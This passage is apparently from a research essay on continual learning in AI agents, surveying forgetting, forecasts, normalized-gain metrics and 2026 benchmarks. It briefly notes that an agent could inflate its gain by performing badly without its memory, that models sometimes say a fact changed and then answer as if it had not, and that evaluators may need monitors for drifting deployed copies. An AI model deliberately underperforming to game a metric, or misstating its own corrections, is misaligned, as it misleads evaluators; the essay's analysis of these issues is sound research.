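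Behrouz and colleagues write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, and they regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to give up some old information to make room for new. Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable is closer to this view than it sounds, because he also argues that the world is far larger than any agent. If so, an agent that keeps learning must eventually lose something, and a cure can only mean that it loses the least useful parts. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan suggests that a model might choose better what to lose if it can work out from its context which task it is doing, because its updates can then target the weights for that task.

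### Small models and short careers

The models in these four projects had between 125 million and 14 billion weights. Sutton and Javed's long-term target is a trillion weights, about 70 times as many as the largest of these models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that none of the most capable models yet learns by updating its weights in this way. AI companies may have tried it with larger models without publishing the results.

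Self-distillation may work better in larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the chemistry questions. Self-distillation did worse than copying the expert at 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. They explain that larger models learn better in context and so make better teachers. If the trend continued, a frontier model would gain more from the method than any model they tested. But three sizes from one family, tested on one task, are too few to establish that the trend would hold for models 70 times larger still.

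The tests were also short. A thousand facts, three skills or one long document is a small part of what an employee learns in six months, and none of the four experiments ran long enough to test for loss of plasticity. Different kinds of update have different weaknesses. Distillation accumulates knowledge steadily but has trouble replacing outdated facts, while reinforcement learning during use replaces them best but is easily misled by unreliable feedback. An employee has to cope with both changing company rules and confusing feedback from bosses.

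### A gap of degree

Greenblatt doesn't think this research has to produce a new kind of learning. He thinks models need to check their own work more reliably and learn more from each update, and that they are improving at both.

He accepts that developers don't continually train their deployed models. He argues that they could, but that the logistics are annoying and the benefit would be small without more focused research. He also thinks it quite plausible that better continual learning will build on in-context learning instead.

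Two kinds of measurement would support Greenblatt if they showed improvement across successive models. For self-checking, researchers could train each model on its own judgments and have people grade the same work independently. A model's judgments will usually drift away from the human grades as training continues. If each new model could go through more updates before drifting, self-checking would be improving in the sense Greenblatt means. For sample efficiency, researchers could count how many examples each model needs to reach a fixed score on newly invented tasks. On existing tasks, a model might need fewer examples only because its developer had already trained it on something similar. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison of three model sizes is a little evidence of this kind, but it measures the advantage of one method over another and doesn't follow models over time.

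The rates matter because a gap of degree can still take a long time to close. If models need $G$ times as much experience as people, and that ratio falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the gap closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

years. Patel's estimate for training puts $G$ at about a million. The relevant gap may be much smaller for a model that has already finished its training and only has to learn a particular job, so the table also includes a gap of a thousand.

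| Yearly improvement | Gap of 1,000 closes in | Gap of 1,000,000 closes in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 years | 20 years |
| 4 times | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 6 years |

Greenblatt's dates aren't especially early. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expected AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and gave about 2033 as his median for AI that beats all humans on the job. That standard is higher than threshold C, yet his date is only a year later than Patel's 2032 for AI that can learn any white-collar job. If AI research were fully automated, he would expect AI to beat all humans on the job within about a year. He and Patel disagree mainly about how AI will get there. Greenblatt expects automated researchers to close whatever gap remains, so human researchers may never have to close it themselves.

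### Why the same papers support "soon" and "a decade"

Someone who expects continual learning soon can point out that four groups made progress within four months. Forgetting fell from 89% to 11% in one experiment and almost disappeared on average in another. Self-distillation works on existing models and gave better results with larger ones. It takes about two and a half times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, which a large company can easily provide. On this view, the remaining work is to combine the methods and scale them up, and Khoja's even odds for 2028 seem reasonable.

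Someone who expects continual learning to take a decade can point out that in every case the researchers supplied the learning signal, as paraphrased facts, expert answers or the text itself. None of the methods learns from a poor result that arrives weeks later without explanation, as feedback does in many jobs. If Javed is right that the necessary algorithms must be used from the start of training, even a successful algorithm would have to wait until someone trained a new frontier model with it.

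The two readings differ most on credit assignment. Several partial remedies for forgetting now have measured results, so a forecaster can reasonably extrapolate from them. This supports early dates for threshold B in work where demonstrations or automatic checks are plentiful. Threshold C also requires learning from rare and ambiguous results. If models get better at this by understanding more about why things succeed or fail, as the human editor does, the ability could come with ordinary progress and Greenblatt's trends would apply. If the ability needs a new idea, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a range as wide as Sutskever's 5 to 20 years is easier to defend than any single date.

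## How to tell learning from better note-keeping

We can't tell from a rising score whether better notes are enough, because scores rise for several reasons. Suppose Patel's AI editor makes better videos in December than it did in June. Its developer may have given it a stronger base model, which would have edited better from its first day. The software around it may have become better at retrieving stored facts, such as which folder holds the logo. Or the editor may have gained skill from experience, so that working on earlier interviews helps it cut a new one that is unlike any of them.

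Skill in this sense doesn't require new weights, as the note-writing agent Eko showed. Unlike a stored fact, skill also helps when the record doesn't contain the answer. Many lessons combine the two. *Continual Learning Exam* links its professional assignments through five kinds of knowledge. An agent can mostly look up data from earlier assignments and the user's preferences, but it has to adapt strategies and ways of using tools to each new case. Professional rules require some looking up and some adapting.

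### Normalized gain

A test of learning needs tasks in which experience can help. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) requires each task to leave room for improvement, have a hidden structure that all its problems share, and give the agent something to learn from. Most existing test questions would be unsuitable, even in a long sequence. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of competition mathematics, where there is no reason to expect that solving one problem will help with the next.

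In one of the benchmark's six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if it took fewer queries. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need only one or two per question.

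Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways. In stateful runs it keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and in stateless runs it starts every problem afresh. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference in reward:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

A strong base model raises both terms, so the subtraction removes its head start. But the raw difference favors systems that start badly, since a system at 0.40 out of 1 can rise by 0.60 and a system at 0.70 by only 0.30. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve, a method they take from education research:

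$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

A result of 0 means that experience made no difference, 1 means that it took the system all the way to the maximum, and a negative number means that it did harm. Suppose the maximum is 1, and experience raises one system from 0.40 to 0.55 and another from 0.70 to 0.73. Their normalized gains are

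$$\frac{0.55-0.40}{1-0.40} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.73-0.70}{1-0.70} = 0.10$$

The second system learned less, but it does better work with or without its experience, and an employer would be right to prefer it today.

The formula's first weakness is noise, which matters more for a system close to the maximum. If bad luck had pulled the second system's stateless score down from a true value of 0.73, its real gain would be zero. The same error of 0.03 in the first system's baseline would still leave a real gain of 0.21. Asawa and colleagues average five stateful runs for nearly every system but run each stateless baseline only once.

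The other weakness is that a system can raise its gain by performing badly without its memory. On the database task, the benchmark's top-ranked system often scored zero in stateless mode, which accounts for much of the gap between its two curves. A developer could exploit this by building an agent that fails without its notes. Asawa therefore recommends reading gain alongside reward and cost.

### Stability and plasticity

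An agent can fail to benefit from experience because it loses lessons that still apply, or because it doesn't take in new ones. Researchers call the ability to keep old lessons stability and the ability to absorb new ones plasticity. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by looking at what happens when conditions change, as they do in the database task after question 20. On the first problem under new conditions, the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on, so they count any gain there as stability. They count gain on all the other problems as plasticity. If $B$ stands for the first problems, $W$ for the others, and $f$ for each group's share of the total, then

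$$\hat g = \underbrace{f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r_B^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r_W^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

The two parts always add up to the total, but the split undercounts stability. Only questions 1 and 21 of the database task belong to $B$, and on question 1 the agent has no experience yet. That leaves one question in 40, so stability can contribute only about 0.025 to the gain even if the agent remembers everything. If an agent kept all its useful knowledge after question 20 and learned nothing more, the split would still count nearly all of its later gain as plasticity. The benchmark's poker task tests retention more directly, because the agent faces an opponent who calls every bet, then a different opponent,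 and then the first one again.

Agents with frozen weights face this trade-off too. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) adapts only the software around a model. A version tuned for plasticity averaged 66.15% accuracy over four tasks and lost an average of 7.87 points to forgetting, while a version tuned for stability averaged 62.00% and lost 1.27 points.

In one transcript from a sales-forecasting task, an agent received a single score of 0.945, decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York, and submitted a flat forecast of about 230 a year. When the next score was slightly lower, it decided that it had predicted too few and submitted a forecast that rose from 321 to 580 over five years. It never used both scores to make a forecast between those two, so Asawa and colleagues class this as a failure of stability.

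Their example of failed plasticity comes from a task about a fictional disease, in which the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies. The fifteenth study covered only eight of the groups, but by then the agent had notes relevant to the other 28. It decided that those 28 belonged to some other study and gave them all the same overall survival rate. One could equally call this a failure to use old knowledge, which suggests that the two labels describe averages better than single mistakes.

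### What a notes file can earn

Gain removes the base model's advantage, but an agent can still show gain by keeping a good notes file. If it writes "electronics prices are in cents" after the first question, it will do better on every later question about those prices. It has learned something, but perhaps only what it could have read in a one-page manual.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes further comparisons to find out where a gain comes from. One gives the agent its full, unedited history. If the agent does better with its own notes than with the full history, the benefit comes from how it selected and organized them, since the history contains more text. Another gives the agent a fixed reference document to search. If it does equally well with the document, building up experience gave it no advantage over having a good manual. A third gives both versions of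 the agent the same amount of computing, in case the stateful one did better only because it thought for longer. Researchers can also stop an agent from writing new notes while letting it read old ones, which shows whether later improvement depends on new lessons.

None of these comparisons shows whether the agent can handle a problem its notes don't cover. Five further signs would help, although none is necessary or sufficient for substantial learning.

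### Transfer to new tasks

The most direct sign of skill is improvement on tasks whose answers aren't in the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes near-repeats of an old task, new variants of it, and different tasks that share some of its structure. An agent could handle a near-repeat by looking up the old answer, so only the other two are good evidence of skill.

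*Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. Each agent revises a written skill over 40 tasks. The researchers then freeze the skill and try it on 80 other tasks, which are kept secret until then. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests whether agents can combine what they learn. It has them practice two basic tasks and then attempt one that takes twice as many actions.

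An agent can appear to learn on the job when its memories only give it general advice. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined cases in which memories from one kind of programming helped with another. The memories mostly supplied sensible working habits, such as making small edits and writing tests when none were available. Specific algorithmic strategies accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. A developer could give every copy of a model advice about working habits from the start. The tests in *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* partly allow for this, because every agent starts with the same general instructions about using tools and checking results.

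Transfer tests can also miss deep expertise that applies only to one job. An editor who knows exactly what Patel's audience enjoys might be no better than a newcomer at cutting wedding videos, so the new tasks should come from the same job.

### Falling cost per task

Experienced workers usually need less time and fewer attempts, and two tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* reward agents for this kind of efficiency. The database task counts queries, and a programming task counts the steps an agent takes to fix a bug.

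Stored facts greatly reduce these counts, so this is the weakest of the five signs on its own. The count can also fall while the total cost rises, because an agent that carries its whole history has more to read with every new task. Even a real fall in cost may only mean that the agent has stopped checking its work. Cost can also rise as an agent improves, because an agent that has learned where mistakes are likely may spend longer on each task and make fewer of them.

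It helps to know which part of the work became easier. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows agents through a series of machine-learning research problems and measures how earlier work changes their starting point, their search and their final result. A better search on an unfamiliar problem would be harder to attribute to note-keeping than a better start, which a saved solution could easily explain.

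### Correcting a belief that has gone out of date

The change after question 20 of the database task makes some of the agent's knowledge misleading. Electronics products get a new column of updated prices, but the old column stays, so an agent that relies on its notes will get a wrong answer and no error message. Other changes are easier to notice, such as a table being given a new name that ends in "legacy".

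*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests measuring how long an agent takes to notice that something has changed, how many steps it needs to recover, how long it repeats the old mistake, and whether the correction damages knowledge that was still right. The agent's own account is not enough, because models sometimes say that a fact has changed and then answer as if it hadn't.

Bad notes can hurt an agent's performance even when nothing has changed. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looks at tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. An AI judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item the agent had followed. Most often the item was wrong. In one case, the record of the original attempt contradicted the rule the agent had drawn from it.

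An agent that relies only on its last few results will look good at correcting itself, because it has few beliefs to correct. Testers can catch this by checking that the agent showed a gain before the change. A good learner can also seem to ignore new evidence. In the benchmark's radio task, an agent uses 90 scans to map which channels are in use. Transmitters often go silent for long periods, so the agent is right to keep a silent channel on its map.

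### Improvement over months

Current tests are short compared with a job. The tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* have 12 to 120 problems each, and *MetaClaw* (2026) uses 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Patel's trial would last about 125 workdays.

The length of a test matters because early gains can reverse, and a test that ends too soon can make an agent look like a successful learner. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its own notes. The notes became more useful at first, then less, until the agent did worse than it would have with no memory.

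Testers can measure how much of a lesson an agent retains by dividing the gain after a delay by the gain right after learning. If an agent's gain on a task was 0.25 in June and 0.20 in September, after three months of other work, it kept 80% of what it had learned. This distinguishes an agent that forgot the lesson from one that never learned it.

An AI system's work may improve over several months for reasons other than learning. The developer may upgrade the model, colleagues may get better at wording their requests, and the firm may tidy its files. A reset copy tested on the same day would benefit from all of these changes too, so comparing it with the system that has been on the job avoids mistaking them for learning. The comparison cannot show that a system is able to learn if its job offers little to learn, just as a person who files invoices may stop improving after a fortnight.

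### A learning curve beside a human's

For threshold C, the best test would give a new employee and an AI the same tasks in the same order, with the same feedback, and plot how quickly each improves. The human curve would also show whether the task can be learned at all. Experts judged that people could learn the hidden structure in the survival task, but no system that Asawa and colleagues tested learned it. If human epidemiologists failed too, the systems' failure would be weak evidence against their ability to learn.

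The comparison is unfair to the person if the test doesn't let her ask colleagues for help, which she would do in a real job. An AI could then match her learning curve and still learn more slowly than most new employees. The comparison can also be unfair to an AI that already knows most of the job, because its curve would be nearly flat. It could look like a poor learner next to someone who improved every week but never performed as well.

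### Whether the distinction matters if the notes work

An employer might reply that the difference between learning and note-keeping doesn't matter if an agent with a good notes file settles insurance claims as well as an experienced employee. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes a related argument, that learning can happen in memory while the model stays fixed. The three thresholds are also based on results.

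The objection holds for any job where someone has already tested the agent. But a forecast has to extend those results to other jobs, so the source of the gain matters. Suppose two agents each have a normalized gain of 0.25 on insurance claims, one because it finds old decisions quickly and the other because it has become better at judging new ones. The first will probably improve only in departments that keep good records, while the second has a better chance of improving elsewhere.

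The distinction between learning and better note-keeping doesn't matter for threshold A, which requires only useful notes. It matters for B, which requires improvement across many kinds of work, and most for C, which includes jobs whose main lessons nobody has written down. It also affects which trend a forecaster should extend. Gains from notes should grow with context windows and better retrieval, while gains from weight updates depend on research into forgetting and credit assignment.

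### Signs outside the laboratory

Most outsiders can't run a company's agent with and without its memory, but they can watch what companies sell and buy. One sign of learning would be a product whose weights change separately for each customer. Cursor Tab doesn't qualify, because it updates one model for all its users. If every law firm had an agent that adjusted its own weights each night, developers would have to be controlling forgetting well enough to sell it. Customers can already fine-tune some models on their own data, but Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, don't count such one-off training as continual learning because it isn't continuous or autonomous. Outsiders could therefore mistake an old service for a new ability. They could also miss real progress if the best agents learned through notes, or if separate weights for each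 customer cost too much to run.

How much a firm would pay to keep an agent's accumulated notes or weights would be better evidence of learning than whether it keeps the same model. A firm might turn down a stronger model because its current AI instance knows the job, but it might also do so because of a long contract or the trouble of getting a new system approved. And if the notes carry over to the new model, a firm could replace an agent that had learned a great deal and lose nothing.

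A third sign would be a fall in purchases of hand-built training environments. Patel illustrates why with the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that he could easily train a model to do it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a training program for every such task in every laboratory would not be worth the cost. A system that learned on the job would not need these programs.

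Purchases could fall for other reasons, such as AI companies generating the environments automatically. They could also stay high after continual learning arrived, because training a model once to use a web browser is cheaper than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this point for common tools. A better sign than a fall in total purchases would therefore be that companies still paid for browser practice but stopped paying for tasks specific to one industry or firm.

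### The UK's indicators

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a broader list. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, sets out eight indicators of progress on what AI systems could not do well as of September 2025. AISI's summary of the report, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), covers work that is hard to check, long tasks, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight. AISI mostly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to be enough for artificial general intelligence, but some of them thought it would be impossible without continual learning.

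AISI treats learning on the job as part of adaptability. It names two existing tests, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and suggests, as a leading indicator, whether models that adapt their own weights move from laboratory demonstrations into real use. Both tests ask questions about long past conversations, so a system that kept better notes but learned no new skill would do well on them. The leading indicator would miss an agent that learned without changing its weights.

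AISI's section on complex environments is a better starting point. It cites Project Vend, in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine and did not make a profit. A second machine, run by a copy of Claude that lost its memory every night, would have shown how much the first copy was learning from its customers.

### Evaluating how a system changes

Developers usually test a model at release and assume that every copy will stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this approach fails for systems that learn, because copies in different offices have different experiences and diverge. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same problem for alignment methods, many of which also assume a single fixed model.

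Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a system through long sequences of work in a controlled setting and testing it at intervals, with its learning paused so that it doesn't learn from the tests. Evaluators could write the sequences in advance, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. The main purpose is to check safety, since a medical system that learned from empathetic conversations, for example, might become worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. The tests would also produce a learning curve and a record of what the system forgot.

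Evaluators could then use these records to train monitors that predict how a deployed copy will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues see two possible obstacles. Small differences in experience might grow until prediction becomes impossible, as with the weather. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behavior, some of which never appeared in testing. Evaluators could confirm either problem with a single bad case, but couldn't rule it out with any number of good runs. Researchers can test simpler learning programs after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody could do this for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user.

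Threshold B requires reliable improvement, which an average gain can't establish. Suppose a company places 100 copies of an agent in 100 offices. After six months, 70 have a normalized gain of 0.25 and 30 have a gain of −0.25. The average is 0.10, the same as if every copy had gained 0.10, but 30 of the offices would be better off wiping their agent's memory.

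## What benchmarks of learning from experience have found

In 2026, several research groups tested AI agents on long series of related tasks. Agents usually did better when they kept their earlier experience, but the benefit varied greatly from task to task, and sometimes the experience made them do worse.

### Six tasks with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench is the broadest comparison of AI systems with memory-wiped copies of themselves. Besides the database, survival, sales, poker and radio tasks, it has a programming task in which an agent fixes nine bugs in one open-source program and then ten in another. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems, each combining a model with a way of keeping experience. The simplest way is plain context, which leaves the whole record of earlier problems in the model's context window. With a notepad, the model revises a page of notes at every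 step. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and summarize it as it grows.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context had the highest average normalized gain, at 25.4%. The table gives the gains of seven systems on each task, calculated from the published totals. All figures are percentages of the possible improvement.

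| System | Radio | Programming | Survival | Database | Poker | Sales | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 25 | 3 | 71 | 25.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 6 | −13 | 44 | 7 | 65 | 23.9 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 11 | −25 | 75 | 18.2 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20 | 27 | −3 | 36 | −2 | 42 | 20.2 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 38 | 7 | −2 | 24 | −4 | 57 | 20.1 |
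| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | −48 | 19 | 0 | 53 | 7.8 |

All twelve systems gained on the sales task, where simply keeping the data helps a lot. The agent forecasts demand at three furniture stores, but each year it sees only one store's sales from the previous year, and older records disappear. An agent that saves every file soon has data from all three stores and can fit a statistical model to it, while a copy with its memory wiped has only one year of data from one store. Remembering also helps on the radio task, because a list of every channel seen so far is most of what an agent needs.

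The survival task requires more interpretation. Its five medical studies use different names for the same measurements and recruit different kinds of patient, and the agent never sees its score. It has to notice for itself when a new study contradicts an old conclusion. Seven of the twelve systems did worse with their experience than without it. The Sonnet notepad had the lowest score of the twelve but the largest raw gain, because its memory-wiped copy scored even lower. No system clearly improved on all six tasks, which threshold B would require.

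In most of these tasks, a gain of 100% would require a perfect score from the first problem onwards. On the database task, for example, an agent would have to answer every question without exploratory queries, including the first, when it can't yet know what the columns mean. A person would also fall short of 100%, though nobody has published by how much, so a gain of 25.4% doesn't mean that the system learned a quarter as much as a person would.

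### The database that changes halfway

The database covers 150,000 products in three categories, and its layout differs between them. For example, electronics has no table of product attributes, and one column for office products holds an outdated average rating, included to mislead. By the eighth question, an agent that remembers its earlier work should know which table holds the electronics reviews and which column marks verified purchases. It can then count the verified purchases with one query, while a copy whose memory has been wiped needs two or three more to learn the layout.

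After question 20, the agent has to notice other changes besides the new price column for electronics and the renamed "legacy" table. Office products get a column for verified purchases, which is empty in 30% of rows. Reviews of musical instruments get separate year and month columns and lose 30% of their original timestamps, so a query that uses the old timestamps still runs but misses some reviews. The "legacy" table, which holds the attributes of musical instruments, also loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

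Claude Code did best on this task. Its average score per question was 0.55 with its experience and 0.21 without. An agent loses a fifteenth of a point for each query, so one that answered every question correctly after about seven queries would score about 0.55. Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems often failed to correct early mistakes about the database, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

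### Newer scores for the same systems

Asawa and colleagues' online leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems on 25 November 2026. It had no results for the Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, although the same website reports scores for all three on other benchmarks. The published gains therefore come from models from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

Some figures on the leaderboard have changed since the paper. The highest gain is now 24.1%, shared by plain context and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the change. Its radio results match the paper's exactly, so the difference must come from other tasks, most likely the survival task. The GPT-5.4 notepad's average doubled from 7.8% to 15.6%. In the paper, its result of −48% on the survival task had lowered that average, and replacing that result with zero would raise the average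 to 15.8%. The team may have rerun or rescored the task.

The results don't clearly show which of the top two systems is better in either version. In the paper, their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 22% to 29% for plain context with Sonnet and from about 18% to 30% for Claude Code.

CL-bench, a different benchmark with almost the same name, tests whether a model can learn from text supplied in its context, so its scores don't measure improvement over a series of tasks.

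### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The gains they measured support this for ACE and most of the notepads. ACE cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as plain context with the same model, and gained less than half as much. But Mem0 matched plain context with GPT-5.4 in the paper, and on the newer leaderboard it leads 22.4% to 18.9%. The notepad also gained more than plain context with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

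*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, giving agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. In independent runs, the agent started every task afresh. In sequential runs, it kept its history, received feedback after each task, and could write or revise skills for later use. Sequential runs scored higher in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and averaged 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for independent runs.

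A third condition tested how much the written skills contributed by letting the agent keep its history and feedback but not write skills. The comparison covered two models in three fields and counted only the tasks on which every condition produced a valid answer. Independent runs averaged 0.469, runs with history alone 0.585, and runs with history and skills 0.582, so the written skills added nothing on average. They helped on tasks with one exact answer but usually hurt on open-ended ones, perhaps because the agent stuck too closely to methods that had worked before.

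Some of this improvement may have little to do with professional ability. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% correct to 86% whether or not it could write skills. Part of such a jump could come from learning how answers must be written to be marked correct. Guan and colleagues likewise ask whether agents build reusable skills or merely adapt to recent feedback and output conventions.

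Memory systems did better in *SCLATE* (2026), which reran the MetaClaw test of simulated workdays with ten models over 346 rounds. Every memory set-up scored higher than having no memory. Adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in notes lowered the score in only 11 of 50 cases, and 8 of those 11 involved one agent whose built-in notes were already good.

The results differ partly because the benchmarks compare memory systems with different alternatives. Continual Learning Bench compares them with a complete record, which mostly fits in the context window because the tasks are short. *SCLATE* compares them with the agent's own notes. The success of plain context shows that today's methods of selecting what to keep lose useful information, but an agent in a real job would still have to select, because six months of office text wouldn't fit in current context windows.

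### When stored experience hurts

Poker is the clearest example of how experience can do harm. The agent plays 120 hands against three simulated opponents, who take turns and never change their strategies. One calls every bet, one folds unless its hand is strong, and one bets aggressively. Bluffing is profitable against the opponent that usually folds but useless against the one that always calls, so applying a lesson from one opponent to the next can lose chips. The Sonnet notepad system won the equivalent of 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) without memory, but only 115 with its notes. Five of the twelve systems won less with experience than without it.

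An accurate lesson can do the same damage if the agent applies it too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports a code-repair experiment that varied only the rule for retrieving stored skills. Making a skill available for every kind of task could lower overall performance, even though the skill helped with the kind it came from. Restricting each skill to its own kind of task could turn the loss into a gain.

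Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, studied programs that repeatedly improve an agent on a set of computer tasks. The improvements built on one another only when the program also checked that each change hadn't made the agent worse at something else.

These results also depend on how closely the tasks in a series are related. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL*, criticize earlier benchmarks for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they are related. Their own benchmark uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. Guan and colleagues did measure the overlap between tasks in their series. Within a window of five tasks, earlier tasks had already called for about 26% of the skills a new task needed, compared with 20% in a random order. Most of the skills each task needed were therefore new, which limits how much any agent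 could have gained from earlier tasks.

### Job ladders without a reset

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to real jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 ladders of five linked assignments each, covering 89 roles. On one ladder, the agent works for a team whose computer chip uses an old open-source design. It first works out which later bug fixes affect the chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing requires satisfying every item on a checklist, 27 on average.

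The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels when it could submit its work only once. In a second run, agents that failed a level were told which broad category of requirement they had missed and could submit again. Claude Code then cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders. Across all 17 systems, the median rise was 5.3 percentage points.

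This rise shows the value of feedback and a second attempt. It doesn't show accumulated learning, because the agent could keep its memory in both runs and neither was compared with a run in which its memory was wiped. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that measuring what agents carry from task to task would require a separate run that resets them before each task. Chance also affects the scores. One system cleared 10.0% of levels with the extra attempt and 11.3% without it.

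The results for successive levels are just as hard to interpret. In the second run, the median system passed the first level on 62.5% of ladders and all five on only 8.3%. An agent that fails the second level automatically fails the three after it, so this drop doesn't by itself show a failure to build on experience. Of the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at the next four. Learning might have kept these rates up as the checklists grew longer, or the ladders on which it reached the later levels might have been easier.

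The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models, the agent programs Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw cleared an average of 28.2% and 16.8% of levels in the second run, respectively. Hermes-Agent may keep experience better, or it may be better at office work. Only a test that resets the agents' stored experience could show which explanation is right.

### Faster starts, similar finishes

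*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* does include a reset. Agents worked through short series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different sets of data, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy kept its files and conversation, and the other started each problem with neither. The main measure of progress is

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B r_{\text{best}}(t)\,dt$$

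where $B$ is the time allowed and $r_{\text{best}}(t)$ is the best score among the solutions found by time $t$, on a test hidden from the agent. If one agent finds a solution worth 0.8 after 6 minutes and another finds an equally good one after 15, they score 0.64 and 0.40, though they finish level. The table multiplies all scores by 100.

| Model | Final score without experience | Change in $U$ with experience | Change in final score |
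|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished much better. On average, the copies with experience were 24 points ahead after a quarter of the time and 1.2 points ahead at the deadline. The advantage came from the first solution; Kimi K3, for example, produced its first about nine minutes earlier with experience. After accounting for how early and how good each agent's first solution was, the researchers found no remaining advantage for any agent, so there is no sign that experience made them better at research itself.

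A smaller experiment tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Before each problem, some agents received summaries of their own earlier experiments on related problems, and others received summaries from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of summary improved the final score by similar amounts compared with no summaries. The summaries may have helped mainly by encouraging good working habits. Detailed summaries could also hurt, and in one case very specific ones kept Sonnet working with a weaker type of forecasting model.

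### Learning an unfamiliar game

Scores have risen fastest on *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test of learning within a single session. It consists of simple computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of colored squares and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. As *Schema* (2026) explains, the score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number that people took on their first try. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions grows quadratically, so an agent that takes far more actions than people did may score close to zero even if it solves the game.

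The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

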